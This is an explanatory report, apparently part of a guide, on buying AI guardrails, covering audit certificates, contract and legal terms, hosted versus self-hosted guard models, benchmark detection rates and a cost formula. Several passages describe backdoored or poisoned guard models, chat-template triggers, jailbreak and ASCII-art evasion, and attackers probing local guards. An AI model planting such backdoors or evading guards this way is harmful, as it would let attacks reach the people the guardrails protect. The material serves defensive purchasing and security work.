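On 30 March, while the dispute was still going on, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would repeat both certifications using Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. TechCrunch covered the change in *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*.

LiteLLM later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the process was complete. The announcement doesn't name the auditor or mention ISO 27001, which had been part of the plan in March. A buyer who needs the ISO certificate should ask for it separately.

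DeepDelver's accusations concern Delve's methods, and being a Delve customer doesn't make LiteLLM's own evidence false. There is also no sign that the certificates were connected to the poisoned packages of March 2026, which LiteLLM traced to the compromised Trivy scanner. The two stories became linked partly because Delve offered free repeat audits on 24 March, the day the malicious packages appeared.

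LiteLLM's second compromise came about six weeks after the new report, but this doesn't show that the new auditor did a bad job. A Type 2 report covers a past period, and LiteLLM relaxed its rule for approving releases in the same week as the attack. The forgotten master key had been exposed since May, but an audit that checks samples could easily miss it, and the key belonged to an experimental tool that may not have been in scope.

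### Which evidence is hardest to fake

The table below runs from the easiest evidence to fake to the hardest.

| Evidence | What faking it takes | What it would have shown in a known incident |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | One false or careless answer | F5, early October 2025: probably nothing, because F5 had permission to delay disclosing its breach |
| Certificate | A careless or dishonest auditor | LiteLLM, October 2026: nothing about the forgotten key |
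| Full audit report | The same auditor, plus many pages of plausible test results | Delve: suspicious wording, if the buyer had several reports to compare |
| Penetration test with findings | A believable account of flaws in a real product | LiteLLM, March 2026: a build system that exposed its publishing token to a scanner, if the test included it |
| Bug bounty record | Control over what outside researchers publish | LiteLLM's key-check flaw: a serious fault and the speed of the fix |
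| Component list with signed builds | Control of the vendor's build system or signing key | LiteLLM, March 2026: packages with no valid build record |
| The customer's own canary tests | Recognising the canaries and treating them differently | LiteLLM's logging fault: the customer's planted key in a log |

A questionnaire is still useful for finding vendors that admit to a problem. But the person answering may not know the truth, or AI may be writing the answers. Kaushik cites as a success that Delve's AI automated 70% of one security questionnaire.

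A full audit report is much more useful than the certificate or badge on a website, because it lists the exceptions, which are the tests the vendor failed. A report with a few minor exceptions is often more convincing than a spotless one. The buyer should read the scope, the end date, the list of excluded suppliers and the controls the auditor expects the customer to operate. IANS recommends checking the audit firm too, including its accreditation, how many clients it audits a year and whether it has a business relationship with the company that supplied the compliance software. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that audit firms in the AICPA's programme have their work reviewed every three years. A buyer can ask for the result.

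A penetration test covers only what the testers were allowed to attack, and many vendors order a test of only their website. Dholakia and Jaff list a shared build environment among the causes of the March compromise, and a tester would have had to examine the build system to find it. The buyer should ask for the findings and the dates of the fixes, because they will learn very little from a letter confirming that a test took place.

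A bug bounty record is harder to fake because outsiders keep their own copies of their reports. Outsiders can also expose slow fixes. HiddenLayer, for example, published the dates of its dealings with the maintainers of guardrails-ai, who took 71 days to release a fix for the flaw in rule files. A long list of past flaws may count in a vendor's favour if it fixed them quickly, because an empty list may only mean that nobody was looking.

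A component list, often called an SBOM, names all the software packages inside a product. After an attack on a popular package, a customer with this list can find out within minutes whether the guardrail contains it. Signatures confirm where the product came from, but they wouldn't have exposed LiteLLM's October release, because the company's own pipeline had signed it.

Canary tests are last because the customer runs them and the vendor doesn't write up the results. A fault that LiteLLM disclosed on 18 March 2026 shows how a simple test could work. When a custom guardrail returned the whole request as its result, LiteLLM could copy that result into its logs, including the header that carries the caller's API key. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the monitoring system that received the traces could then read the key. A customer who sent a request with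 a unique fake key and then searched the logs for it would have found the fault in an afternoon.

The customer can search only its own logs this way. To detect a theft from the vendor's systems, it has to wait for the thief to use the planted key, as Dragos did, and a thief who copies prompts without using the key leaves no trace. A buyer should combine canaries with an audit report, which at least covers the vendor's internal operations.

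### Contract terms that matter

Standard terms usually protect the vendor that wrote them, and a small customer may not be able to change much. The following terms are the ones worth negotiating.

The retention clause should name every kind of copy and set a maximum period for each. It should also cover text that reaches the vendor in support tickets. A promise such as "We do not store prompts" may not cover flagged messages, error logs, backups or samples saved for software testing. Together AI lost samples saved for testing, and MiniMax's security tool kept links from requests marked for zero retention.

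The contract should have a separate clause on training with customers' messages, which should also cover using them to tune detectors and build lists of attacks. These uses should require the customer to opt in, because opting out later can't undo training that has already happened.

The customer needs a current list of the vendor's subprocessors, notice before the vendor adds one (30 days is common), and the right to end the contract if it objects. The vendor should have to impose the same retention and training limits that bind it on every company in the chain.

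Many contracts require vendors to report a breach within 72 hours. That may be soon enough for stolen text, but it is far too slow for stolen keys. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours of the October release. A customer who heard three days later could have paid for three days of somebody else's AI use. The contract should set a much shorter deadline for exposed credentials, counted from when the vendor suspects a theft, because confirming one can take weeks.

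A hospital with the right to audit a vendor is unlikely to send inspectors to its office, and a vendor with 500 customers couldn't receive inspectors from all of them. A more practical clause entitles the customer to the full audit report each year, the findings of penetration tests, and written answers after an incident. It should also permit the customer to test the guardrail by sending known attacks and canary credentials through the service, because standard terms often forbid customers to probe a system.

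When the contract ends, the vendor should delete the customer's text, policies and keys by a fixed date, have its subprocessors do the same, and confirm this in writing. Backups may take longer to delete. If a court orders the vendor to keep any of this material, the vendor should tell the customer unless the law forbids it.

So many guardrail companies have changed hands since 2025 that a buyer should expect another sale during the contract. The contract should require the vendor to announce a change of ownership promptly, let the customer leave without a penalty, and refund any prepaid fees. It should also hold the new owner to the existing limits on data retention and training, since that owner might want to combine the customer's prompts with data from its other products. Users of free software have no such protection. When Harvey bought Guardrails AI, people who used only the open-source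 framework had no contract to enforce.

A cap on the vendor's total liability can undo much of this. Vendors commonly set the cap at one year's fees. If a hypothetical hospital pays $10,000 a year and a breach costs it $1 million, the cap would leave the hospital with $990,000 of the loss. Customers often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, and it may be worth giving up a discount to get one.

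### What the law already requires

Some of these terms are compulsory, depending mostly on who the customer is and whether it buys a service or software.

#### Personal data under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a hospital that decides why and how to use patients' data is the controller. A guardrail vendor that handles the data on the hospital's behalf is a processor. Under Article 28, the hospital may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and it must have a written contract with them.

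That contract must limit the vendor to the hospital's documented instructions and bind its staff to confidentiality. The vendor needs the hospital's authorisation to use subprocessors, must give them the same duties, and remains liable to the hospital if they fail to meet them. The vendor must also delete or return the data when the service ends, supply the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits. European law therefore requires most of the clauses discussed above as a minimum, but leaves the details to the parties.

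The rule on instructions also affects training. If the vendor decides for itself to use patients' messages to improve its product, the law treats it as a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis, which is hard to find for health data, and a clause in its standard terms does not by itself make the use lawful.

After a breach, the vendor must notify the hospital "without undue delay", and the hospital normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the data protection authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. The current rules apply unless and until the European Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal. Even then, the deadline the hospital agrees with its vendor would still apply.

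HIPAA, the US health privacy law, similarly requires a vendor that handles a hospital's patient records to sign a special contract and report breaches within 60 days, so the hospital will want to negotiate a shorter deadline.

#### Financial firms under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers the technology services they buy, which would include a hosted guardrail. Each firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and each contract must state where the vendor processes data, what help it gives during an incident, and how the firm gets its data back if the vendor goes bankrupt.

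The requirements are stricter if the service supports a critical or important function. A guardrail on an agent that makes payments might well qualify, but one on a chatbot that gives branch opening hours probably wouldn't. For such functions, the firm needs full rights of access, inspection and audit, and a plan for leaving the vendor without interrupting the firm's business.

DORA reaches most vendors only through these contracts. European regulators directly oversee a small group of suppliers they designate as critical. The first list, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails. A start-up that sells guardrails would normally face questions from its customers, not the regulator.

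#### Software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products, including software that customers install. It applies to a guardrail sold as a library, container or browser extension, and to any of the vendor's cloud services that the extension needs to function. A guardrail that customers reach only over the internet is generally a service and falls outside the act, though other EU security rules may apply.

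The act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. It must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, and it must also inform affected users.

An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into the product or onto users' systems, so a poisoned release qualifies. The act mostly exempts open-source software that nobody sells, so its effect on a project like LiteLLM, which has free and paid versions, depends on how the company supplies each.

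#### American banks

In June 2023 the three main federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on dealing with outside companies. It covers the whole relationship, from checking a vendor before signing to monitoring it and planning how to leave. Under the guidance, banks should take more care when a vendor supports a critical activity, and they stay responsible for work they hand to somebody else. The guidance isn't a law, but examiners refer to it when they inspect a bank.

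A separate, binding rule requires a bank to tell its regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. Companies that provide certain services to banks must warn their bank customers as soon as possible, but only if an incident has disrupted the service for four hours or more, or probably will. An intruder who copied prompts without disrupting the service wouldn't trigger the vendor's duty, so the bank has to cover that case in the contract.

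| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The vendor, as processor | The customer | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | The customer, as controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
| DORA | The financial firm | Its regulator | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The software's manufacturer | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller report |
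| US incident rule | The bank | Its regulator | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident occurred |
| US incident rule | The service provider | The bank | As soon as possible, for disruptions of four hours or more |

A bank in the EU may have to report an incident to its regulator within 24 hours, while its vendor's standard contract gives the vendor 72 hours to notify the bank. The bank isn't legally required to report an incident it doesn't know about, but a regulator may ask why it signed such a contract.

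### Whether all of this is paperwork

Many security engineers regard audits and contracts as theatre, and the Delve affair strengthened their case. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver argues that, whether or not the accusations are true, the market for these reports rests on trust and oversight hasn't kept up with demand for fast, cheap certificates. Buyers share the blame, since a buyer who wants only a document for the file has no reason to pay extra for a demanding auditor. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted by IANS, sees hundreds of companies' readiness to accept ready-made evidence as proof that the market has put speed first.

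The objection is right that documents don't prevent intrusions. No contract clause would have cancelled LiteLLM's master key. But the objection is a weaker argument for skipping the documents. A false statement in a contract gives the customer grounds to sue or leave, which a false statement in a sales call may not. An accountant who signs off on invented tests risks losing the right to practise. The accusation against Delve also depended on having hundreds of written reports to compare.

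*The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the US law firm Jackson Lewis, warns against treating a SOC 2 report as a box to tick. This seems sensible, since the value of such documents depends on whether anyone uses them. A hospital can learn about a vendor by reading the exceptions in the report, asking about them and running its own canary test. If the vendor is a start-up with little money, rights to information may be worth more than the right to damages, because the hospital can use them before a breach and a bankrupt company can't pay for one afterwards.

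## Choosing between a hosted and a self-hosted guardrail

A hospital may not want its patients' messages on a guardrail vendor's servers, even after reading the vendor's audit report and negotiating a good contract. It could keep the messages away from the vendor by running the guardrail itself or by relying on the filters its model provider already supplies. But if it runs its own guardrail, it has to patch the software, protect the keys and pick a guard model that works itself.

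### Four ways to get a guardrail

With a hosted service, the vendor runs the servers, installs security fixes and retrains the detectors. In exchange, it reads the text.

Many vendors also sell software that runs in the customer's own cloud, but these products differ in what they still send to the vendor. When customers run Trend Micro's guardrail in their own Amazon account, Trend Micro receives only the scan results. With Pangea's *AI Guard Edge Deployment*, the text stays with the customer while Pangea's cloud manages configuration, updates and monitoring. An intruder at Pangea would find no prompts from these customers, but might be able to change their settings and let attacks through.

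Microsoft supplies its content filter as a container that has to contact Microsoft for billing. If ten attempts, made 10 to 15 minutes apart, fail, the container stops serving requests. A hospital running it on its own servers could lose its guardrail about two hours after its internet connection failed. Customers who want to run the container offline must ask Microsoft for approval, and the product is still a preview that doesn't meet the company's usual standards for stability and support.

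The hospital could do without a vendor by running an open-weight guard model, whose parameters anyone can download. It would then have no outside support for problems such as the model blocking questions about insulin.

Built-in filters from the model provider are the simplest option. The provider already reads every prompt, so using its filters doesn't give another company access to the data. However, they can't keep data from the provider, and they may enforce the provider's rules rather than the hospital's. A single mistake or break-in at the provider could also affect both the model and the filter that checks it.

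| Option | Risks that disappear | Risks that move to the customer | Risks that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | None | Few | An intruder at the vendor can copy text or falsify verdicts |
| Vendor's software in the customer's cloud | Theft of text from the vendor, if the software sends none out | Late patches, weak passwords, outages | Malicious updates and the vendor's detection mistakes |
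| Open-weight model run in-house | Dependence on a guardrail vendor | The same, plus choosing, testing and replacing the model | Missed attacks, and tampering before the download |
| Model provider's filters | Exposure to an additional company | Few | The provider's access to the text, and attacks its filters miss |

Compromised packages like those of LiteLLM and guardrails-ai can reach customers in any row that involves installing software.

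### How well open-weight guards detect attacks

Self-hosting makes sense only if downloadable guard models aren't much worse than the ones vendors run, and the best independent comparison suggests they aren't. That comparison, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant.

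In one test, each system received 1,100 clearly harmful requests and 300 clearly harmless ones. The test was repeated five times for every system in the table except Azure's, which was tested once.

| System | Where it ran | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Rented GPU | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Rented GPU | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 s |
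| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Rented GPU | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.19 s |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | Lakera | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Together AI | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not timed |

The first three, all open-weight models, caught more than any of the commercial services. Llama Guard 4 is also open-weight, so open weights don't guarantee good detection. Detection also depends on the settings. Qwen3Guard labels some messages "controversial", which the table counts as harmful. If the customer lets those messages through, the larger model's detection falls to 82.3%.

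A guardrail's average catch rate can hide a weakness in one category. OpenAI's service caught only 46% of requests about invading someone's privacy, while both Qwen3Guard models caught 93%. On self-harm, which a hospital would care about, the larger Qwen3Guard model and Lakera Guard each caught 91%, but the smaller Qwen3Guard model caught 80%.

Lakera Guard did better on prompt injection, the main danger for an agent that reads other people's documents. It caught 95.6% of the injections in two public test sets but also flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. PIGuard, a small open model, caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless prompts. None of the general-purpose language models tested caught more than 69.2%, though Waibl and colleagues had prompted them to look for harm rather than injections.

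Jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules, were harder for the open detectors. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of them, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The second figure overstates the problem for a hospital, because few patients would put a question about visiting hours inside a fake system command, and the hospital might not mind blocking those who did. PIGuard caught 72.7% of jailbreaks and flagged 58.5% of those harmless requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, a general model that a large customer could run itself, caught 88.2% and flagged 14.7%, but took an average of 2.5 seconds per check. Changing suppliers wouldn't have helped much against text drawn as ASCII art, because 17 of the 19 systems in this test caught less than half of it.

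Built-in filters are difficult to compare with any of these, because providers such as Anthropic run them around their own models and don't sell them separately. In the tests, when the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge harmful prompts, Google's filter blocked about 42 of the 100 prompts about harming children, and most of its blocks were in that category. Customers concerned about other harms shouldn't assume that the provider's filter covers those harms.

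The comparison may be unfair to Lakera Guard, because customers normally adjust the default policy to their own traffic. It also leaves out borderline requests, long conversations, agents carrying out tasks and messages from real customers.

#### Why the false-alarm figures disagree

The missing borderline requests probably explain a large disagreement between studies. *Exstill* (2026), a paper mainly about a computer chip, compares its developers' own guard models with four public ones on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. The two Qwen3Guard models and a guard model from OpenAI flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the harmless items, while the developers' larger model flagged 9.8%. Llama Guard 4 flagged the fewest, at 6.8%, but was much worse at finding harmful text.

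The small Qwen3Guard model was in both studies. It flagged 0.7% of the harmless prompts in one and at least 17.8% in the other. The developers' interest in promoting their product is unlikely to explain all of this 25-fold difference. Public benchmarks often include harmless questions that sound alarming, like the nurse's question about a fatal dose of morphine, while Waibl and colleagues chose prompts that were clearly harmless. Real traffic is somewhere in between, and a hospital probably gets more of these alarming-sounding questions than a shoe shop does.

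*SoK* (2025), an earlier academic comparison of jailbreak guardrails, found that no guardrail was best on all four of detection, delay, memory use and false alarms. Meta's Prompt Guard got the best combined score despite signs of weak detection, so a buyer should check the separate figures before trusting a ranking.

### Speed and hardware

Running the guard in-house doesn't make it noticeably faster or slower for most users. In the independent test, Qwen3Guard took 190 milliseconds on a rented GPU and Lakera Guard took 210, including network time. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's account of its own hosted guardrail, reports a median of 53 milliseconds, with one request in 20 taking more than half a second. It also collects published figures for Lakera Guard, which average 140 milliseconds and range from 51 to 305.

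Latency figures depend heavily on the setup. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports timings for 15 guard models, including its own, which took 14.3 milliseconds in one configuration and 32.75 in another. A model with 1 billion parameters was faster than one with 0.6 billion.

A self-hosted guardrail can be too slow for a chatbot if it runs a large model on a small machine. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a test of a 14-billion-parameter model on one Apple computer. On its own, the model recognised only 50 of 200 malicious inputs, with a median response time of 0.31 seconds. With NVIDIA's open-source NeMo Guardrails around it, the system caught 189, but the median rose to 14.14 seconds because each message that passed needed three calls to the model, one after another. That delay could be acceptable for an overnight scan of security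 logs, but a patient waiting for a chatbot's answer would probably give up.

Hardware is expensive for a small customer mainly because it sits idle. Waibl and colleagues rented their GPU for $2.39 an hour. At 0.19 seconds a check, a hospital's 10,000 daily messages would need about 32 minutes of GPU time, or $1.30 a day. But the GPU has to be ready whenever a patient writes, and renting it all year costs about $21,000, or twice that with a spare.

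Self-hosting costs much less per prompt for customers with enough traffic to check many prompts at once. When the researchers checked hundreds of prompts at once on a cheaper GPU, the cost per 1,000 prompts fell from 12.9 cents to 0.4 cents. A hosted vendor can get a similar saving by pooling many small customers' traffic.

Some guards can run without a GPU. Lakera's *Sizing Guide* recommends four processor cores and 20 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary server has. Newer documentation from Check Point, which now owns the product, describes running the detectors on GPUs, so a customer who budgeted from the older guide could underestimate the hardware cost.

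### The case against self-hosting

A self-hosting customer has to notice, test and install each update that a hosted vendor would install for everyone. A January 2025 release of Check Point's container improved the models that detect prompt attacks and dealt with four known security flaws. Self-hosting customers got neither change until they installed the release.

Control over updates has advantages too. The same release limited the personal-data detector to phone numbers in the US format, to reduce false alarms. A British hospital that tested new versions before installing them could have noticed that the detector no longer caught its patients' numbers. The vendor of a hosted service might have applied the update without asking the hospital.

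Customers who wait for an official warning before upgrading may also upgrade too late. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) covers research by the cloud security company Wiz, including a flaw that let strangers bypass LiteLLM's login and reach the tools an AI agent uses. LiteLLM fixed it in April 2026. Attackers used it against Wiz's decoy servers ten weeks later, on 7 July, and its entry in the public list of flaws appeared the next day. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers using this kind of flaw and another that let them run commands on the server.

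Some customers never change the default password. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet and found that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example master key from the installation instructions. Of those, 191 required no login at all. On versions older than 1.82.0, an attacker with that key could take full control in one request by registering a custom guardrail, because the gateway ran the guardrail's code immediately.

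Other scans found similar carelessness. Criminal IP, which maps devices on the internet, found more than 2,000 exposed LiteLLM gateways in April 2026. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Speed Defeats AI Security* reports that 31% of the more than 5,200 Ollama servers in one scan required no credentials. Ollama is a program for hosting open-weight models, and a hospital could easily use it to run its guard model.

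These scans overstate the danger for a careful customer. They count only servers that are open to the internet, so they would miss a guardrail container on a private network. They also can't show what share of all self-hosting customers make such mistakes. But they show that hundreds of organisations trusted with other people's data and their own cloud keys missed a step that takes a minute. A vendor that can spread the cost of a security team over 500 customers is less likely to miss it.

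### Tampered guard models

A self-hosting customer also has to trust the file that contains the model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. That is about one in 2,500, and the risk is presumably much lower for a customer who downloads from a well-known developer's own page.

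Scanners can look for malicious code, but a backdoor in the model's parameters is harder to find because it isn't code. An attacker creates one by training the model to behave normally unless the input contains a certain phrase, and then to give the answer the attacker wants. A guard model with such a backdoor would pass ordinary tests and still approve any message containing the phrase. Trend Micro warns that component lists and code analysis are poorly suited to finding these backdoors.

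An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Open-weight models usually come with a chat template, a short piece of text and code that formats each message before the model reads it. Pillar Security found that, in a common model file format, an attacker can hide instructions in the template that take effect only when a trigger phrase appears. The Guardrail's *Weekly Digest* (2026) summarises a paper by Fogel, Hofman, Cohen and colleagues, who built backdoors this way without changing the parameters and found that current security scans missed them. In a guard model, the hidden instructions could tell it to call a message safe.

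Defenders have an advantage with templates because a person can read them. A hospital's engineer could compare the template with the original developer's in a few minutes. For the parameters, the engineer can only check that the file's hash matches the one the developer published. The hash check catches tampering by whoever copied or repackaged the file, but not tampering by the developer or someone who broke into the developer's account.

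Hosted guards can have backdoors too, and customers can't inspect the model file. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that corrupting 1% of the data used to retrain Llama Guard 4 could make it miss up to 96% of attacks containing a trigger. Any vendor that retrains its guard on attacks collected from the public faces this risk.

### Ways to send a vendor less

A customer who prefers a hosted guardrail can still limit what the vendor receives. Each way of doing this makes detection somewhat worse, and nobody has measured most of these losses on guardrails.

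#### Removing secrets and names first

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) explains how to remove personal data from calls to a language model. A program on the customer's side replaces each name or number with a placeholder such as [PERSON_1] before sending the text, and puts the real values back into the answer if needed. It finds them using a model that recognises names, search patterns for things like phone numbers, and the customer's own records. The hospital already knows which patient has logged in, so it can search for that patient's details directly.

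Passwords and keys are the best things to remove, because a guardrail rarely needs them to judge a message. McDaniel recommends blocking them on the employee's laptop, as GitGuardian's product does. He has an obvious interest, but the advice follows from the Dragos study, in which attackers tried some stolen keys within hours.

The removal never catches everything. *Guarding Your Conversations* (2025) cites a test on 100 clinical letters in which a locally run Llama model found 98.05% of the personal data. If 200 of the hospital's messages each day identify a patient and the program misses 2% of them, four a day still go out with the patient identified. That model had 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the larger Qwen3Guard, so a hospital with the hardware to run it could run its own guard model instead.

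*Redakto* (2026) found that text with the personal data removed remained useful for a variety of language tasks, but guardrail checks were not among them. Removing the data probably harms some checks more than others. With consistent placeholders, a guardrail can still detect that a reply to [PERSON_1] mentions [PERSON_2], which may be a leak, but it can't recognise a threat against a particular doctor if the name has been removed.

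The customer should also send the model the same redacted text that the guardrail receives. Otherwise, an attacker could put an instruction where the redaction program will mistake it for personal data and remove it from the guardrail's copy, while the model still receives it.

#### Checking locally and escalating doubtful cases

The customer could run a small guard model itself and send the vendor only the messages that model can't classify confidently. For example, if the model scores each message from 0 (surely safe) to 1 (surely harmful), the customer could handle messages scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7 locally and send the rest to the vendor.

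*CT0* (2026) tested such a rule on cybersecurity decisions. A quick check scored each case, and the doubtful 15%, with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, went to a slower step that wrote out its answer. The quick check was right on 94.8% of all cases and 99.6% of those it kept. A guardrail that sent on the same share would show the vendor about one message in seven. *Gate AI* does something similar inside its own service, where a fast first check settles about 90% of requests.

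*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which tested small guards on CPUs, found that sending on a wider band of doubtful scores costs more but misses fewer attacks. For instance, if the guard blocks messages that score above 0.15, a band from 0.10 to 0.20 sends on only the borderline messages, while a band from 0 to 0.30 also sends on every message that looks safe.

This design misses attacks that the local model confidently classifies as safe, because the vendor never sees them. According to *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), the combination beats the second model alone only if the first model is more accurate than the second on the cases it keeps.

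Putting a local guard in front of a vendor can stop more or fewer attacks than using the vendor alone. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, the local guard blocks 50, passes 30 to the vendor and confidently approves 20. If the vendor catches 90% of what it receives, the two together stop 77, while the vendor alone would have stopped 90. A better local guard that blocked 65, still passed on 30 and approved only 5 would bring the total to 92.

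Attackers will look for messages that the local model approves with confidence, and if the model is open-weight, they can test messages on their own copy. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a model's confidence stays reliable on altered input. The messages sent to the vendor may also be more sensitive than average, since messages the local model is unsure about, like flagged ones, tend to be about difficult subjects.

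#### Side calls without provider keys

With a side call, the customer can use a hosted detector without giving the vendor its model provider's keys. agentgateway's *Azure AI Content Safety* describes a customer-run gateway that sends text to Microsoft for checking, then blocks the message if the result exceeds the customer's limits. In this setup, Microsoft's service works with other companies' models.

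A customer can withhold the keys without weakening detection, but the vendor will miss some attacks if it lacks context. A vendor that receives only the latest message can't recognise an attack spread over ten harmless-looking ones, and without a user ID it can't tell that the same person has tried 40 variations that day. The customer could give each user a random ID that changes daily, which would let the vendor spot the 40 attempts without learning who made them.

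### When a guardrail pays for itself

Adding any guardrail is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm and cost it adds. As a formula, the guardrail pays when

*r* × *d* × *L* > *p* × *V* + *C*

On the left, *r* is the number of attacks a year that would otherwise succeed, *d* is the share the guardrail stops, and *L* is the loss from each successful attack. On the right, *p* is the yearly chance that someone compromises the vendor, *V* is the customer's loss if that happens, and *C* is the yearly cost of fees, outages and false alarms.

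Suppose a hospital would suffer 20 successful attacks a year at $20,000 each. The vendor has a 2% chance each year of being compromised, which would cost the hospital $5 million, and the other costs come to $60,000. The right-hand side is then 2% × $5 million + $60,000 = $160,000.

The guardrail breaks even if it stops 40% of the attacks. Stopping half would prevent $200,000 of losses, more than the guardrail costs, but stopping 35% would prevent only $140,000, and the hospital would be better off without it.

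The result is just as sensitive to the vendor's security. For a guardrail that stops half the attacks, it changes when the vendor's yearly chance of compromise passes 2.8%, and no buyer can tell from an audit report whether that chance is 2% or 3%.

The count should also include only attacks that get past the hospital's existing defences. Suppose the model provider's built-in filters stop 10 of the 20. A hosted guardrail would then have to stop 80% of the remaining 10 to be worthwhile, and those attacks have already got past one filter. Turning on the built-in filters before shopping for a guardrail is therefore sensible, since they add no new vendor risk and may cost very little.

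Averaging also makes a 2% chance of losing $5 million equal to a certain loss of $100,000. A small hospital might survive losing $100,000 but not $5 million, in which case it should set a stricter requirement for the guardrail than the formula gives.

#### The same test for self-hosting

For a self-hosted guardrail, *p* becomes the yearly chance that someone breaks into the installation, and *V* depends on what they find there. The figures below are again illustrative. *C* stays at $60,000, assuming the fees saved will pay for a GPU and some of an engineer's time.

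| Installation | *p* | *V* | *p* × *V* + *C* | Share of attacks it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 2% | $5 million | $160,000 | 40% |
| Isolated container, well maintained | 2% | $500,000 | $70,000 | 17.5% |
| Isolated container, badly maintained | 10% | $500,000 | $110,000 | 27.5% |
| Gateway with stored keys and logs, well maintained | 2% | $5 million | $160,000 | 40% |
| Gateway with stored keys and logs, badly maintained | 10% | $5 million | $560,000 | Impossible |

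The container has a low *V* because it holds no provider keys and stores no text, so an intruder gets only the messages that pass through during the intrusion. This makes it worth using even if it is badly maintained. The badly maintained gateway would lose money even if it stopped all 20 attacks, because that would save only $400,000.

Self-hosting comes out ahead in these figures mainly because the container holds less than the hosted service does. A hosted service could lower its own *V* by deleting text promptly and accepting side calls without keys. Staff costs could also reverse the ranking. If the hospital had to hire an engineer for $150,000 a year, the total cost of the isolated container would rise to $220,000, and the container would have to stop 55% of the attacks.

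#### Inputs that nobody has measured well

Fees and hardware prices are easy to find, but most of the other numbers are guesses. Few organisations know how many attacks on their chatbots succeed, because a successful attack often looks like an ordinary conversation. The loss from each successful attack also varies, from an embarrassing screenshot to a stolen database.

None of the evaluations above measured *d*, the share of a particular customer's attacks that the guardrail stops. Benchmarks test guardrails on prompts that researchers wrote or collected, while a customer's attackers may keep trying until something works. A guardrail that catches 95% of a benchmark could stop far fewer than 95% of determined attackers.

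Nobody has published a yearly breach rate for guardrail vendors that could be used for *p*, and the studies of routers and model hosts looked at different kinds of companies. Any estimate of *V* is supported by even less evidence, because no public case shows what a leak of a guardrail vendor's stored prompts costs a customer.

False alarms could outweigh everything else in the formula. The hospital's chatbot handles 3.65 million messages a year. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of them and each mistake costs the hospital $1 in staff time, false alarms cost $36,500 a year, which fits within the $60,000. At 20%, close to what some tests found, they cost $730,000, and the guardrail would cost more than it saves at any detection rate.

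This is also the easiest unknown for a buyer to measure. The hospital can run a candidate guardrail on its own traffic for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and have someone read a sample of what it flags. An open-weight model is convenient for such a trial because the hospital can start the same day, without signing a contract or sending its messages to anyone else.
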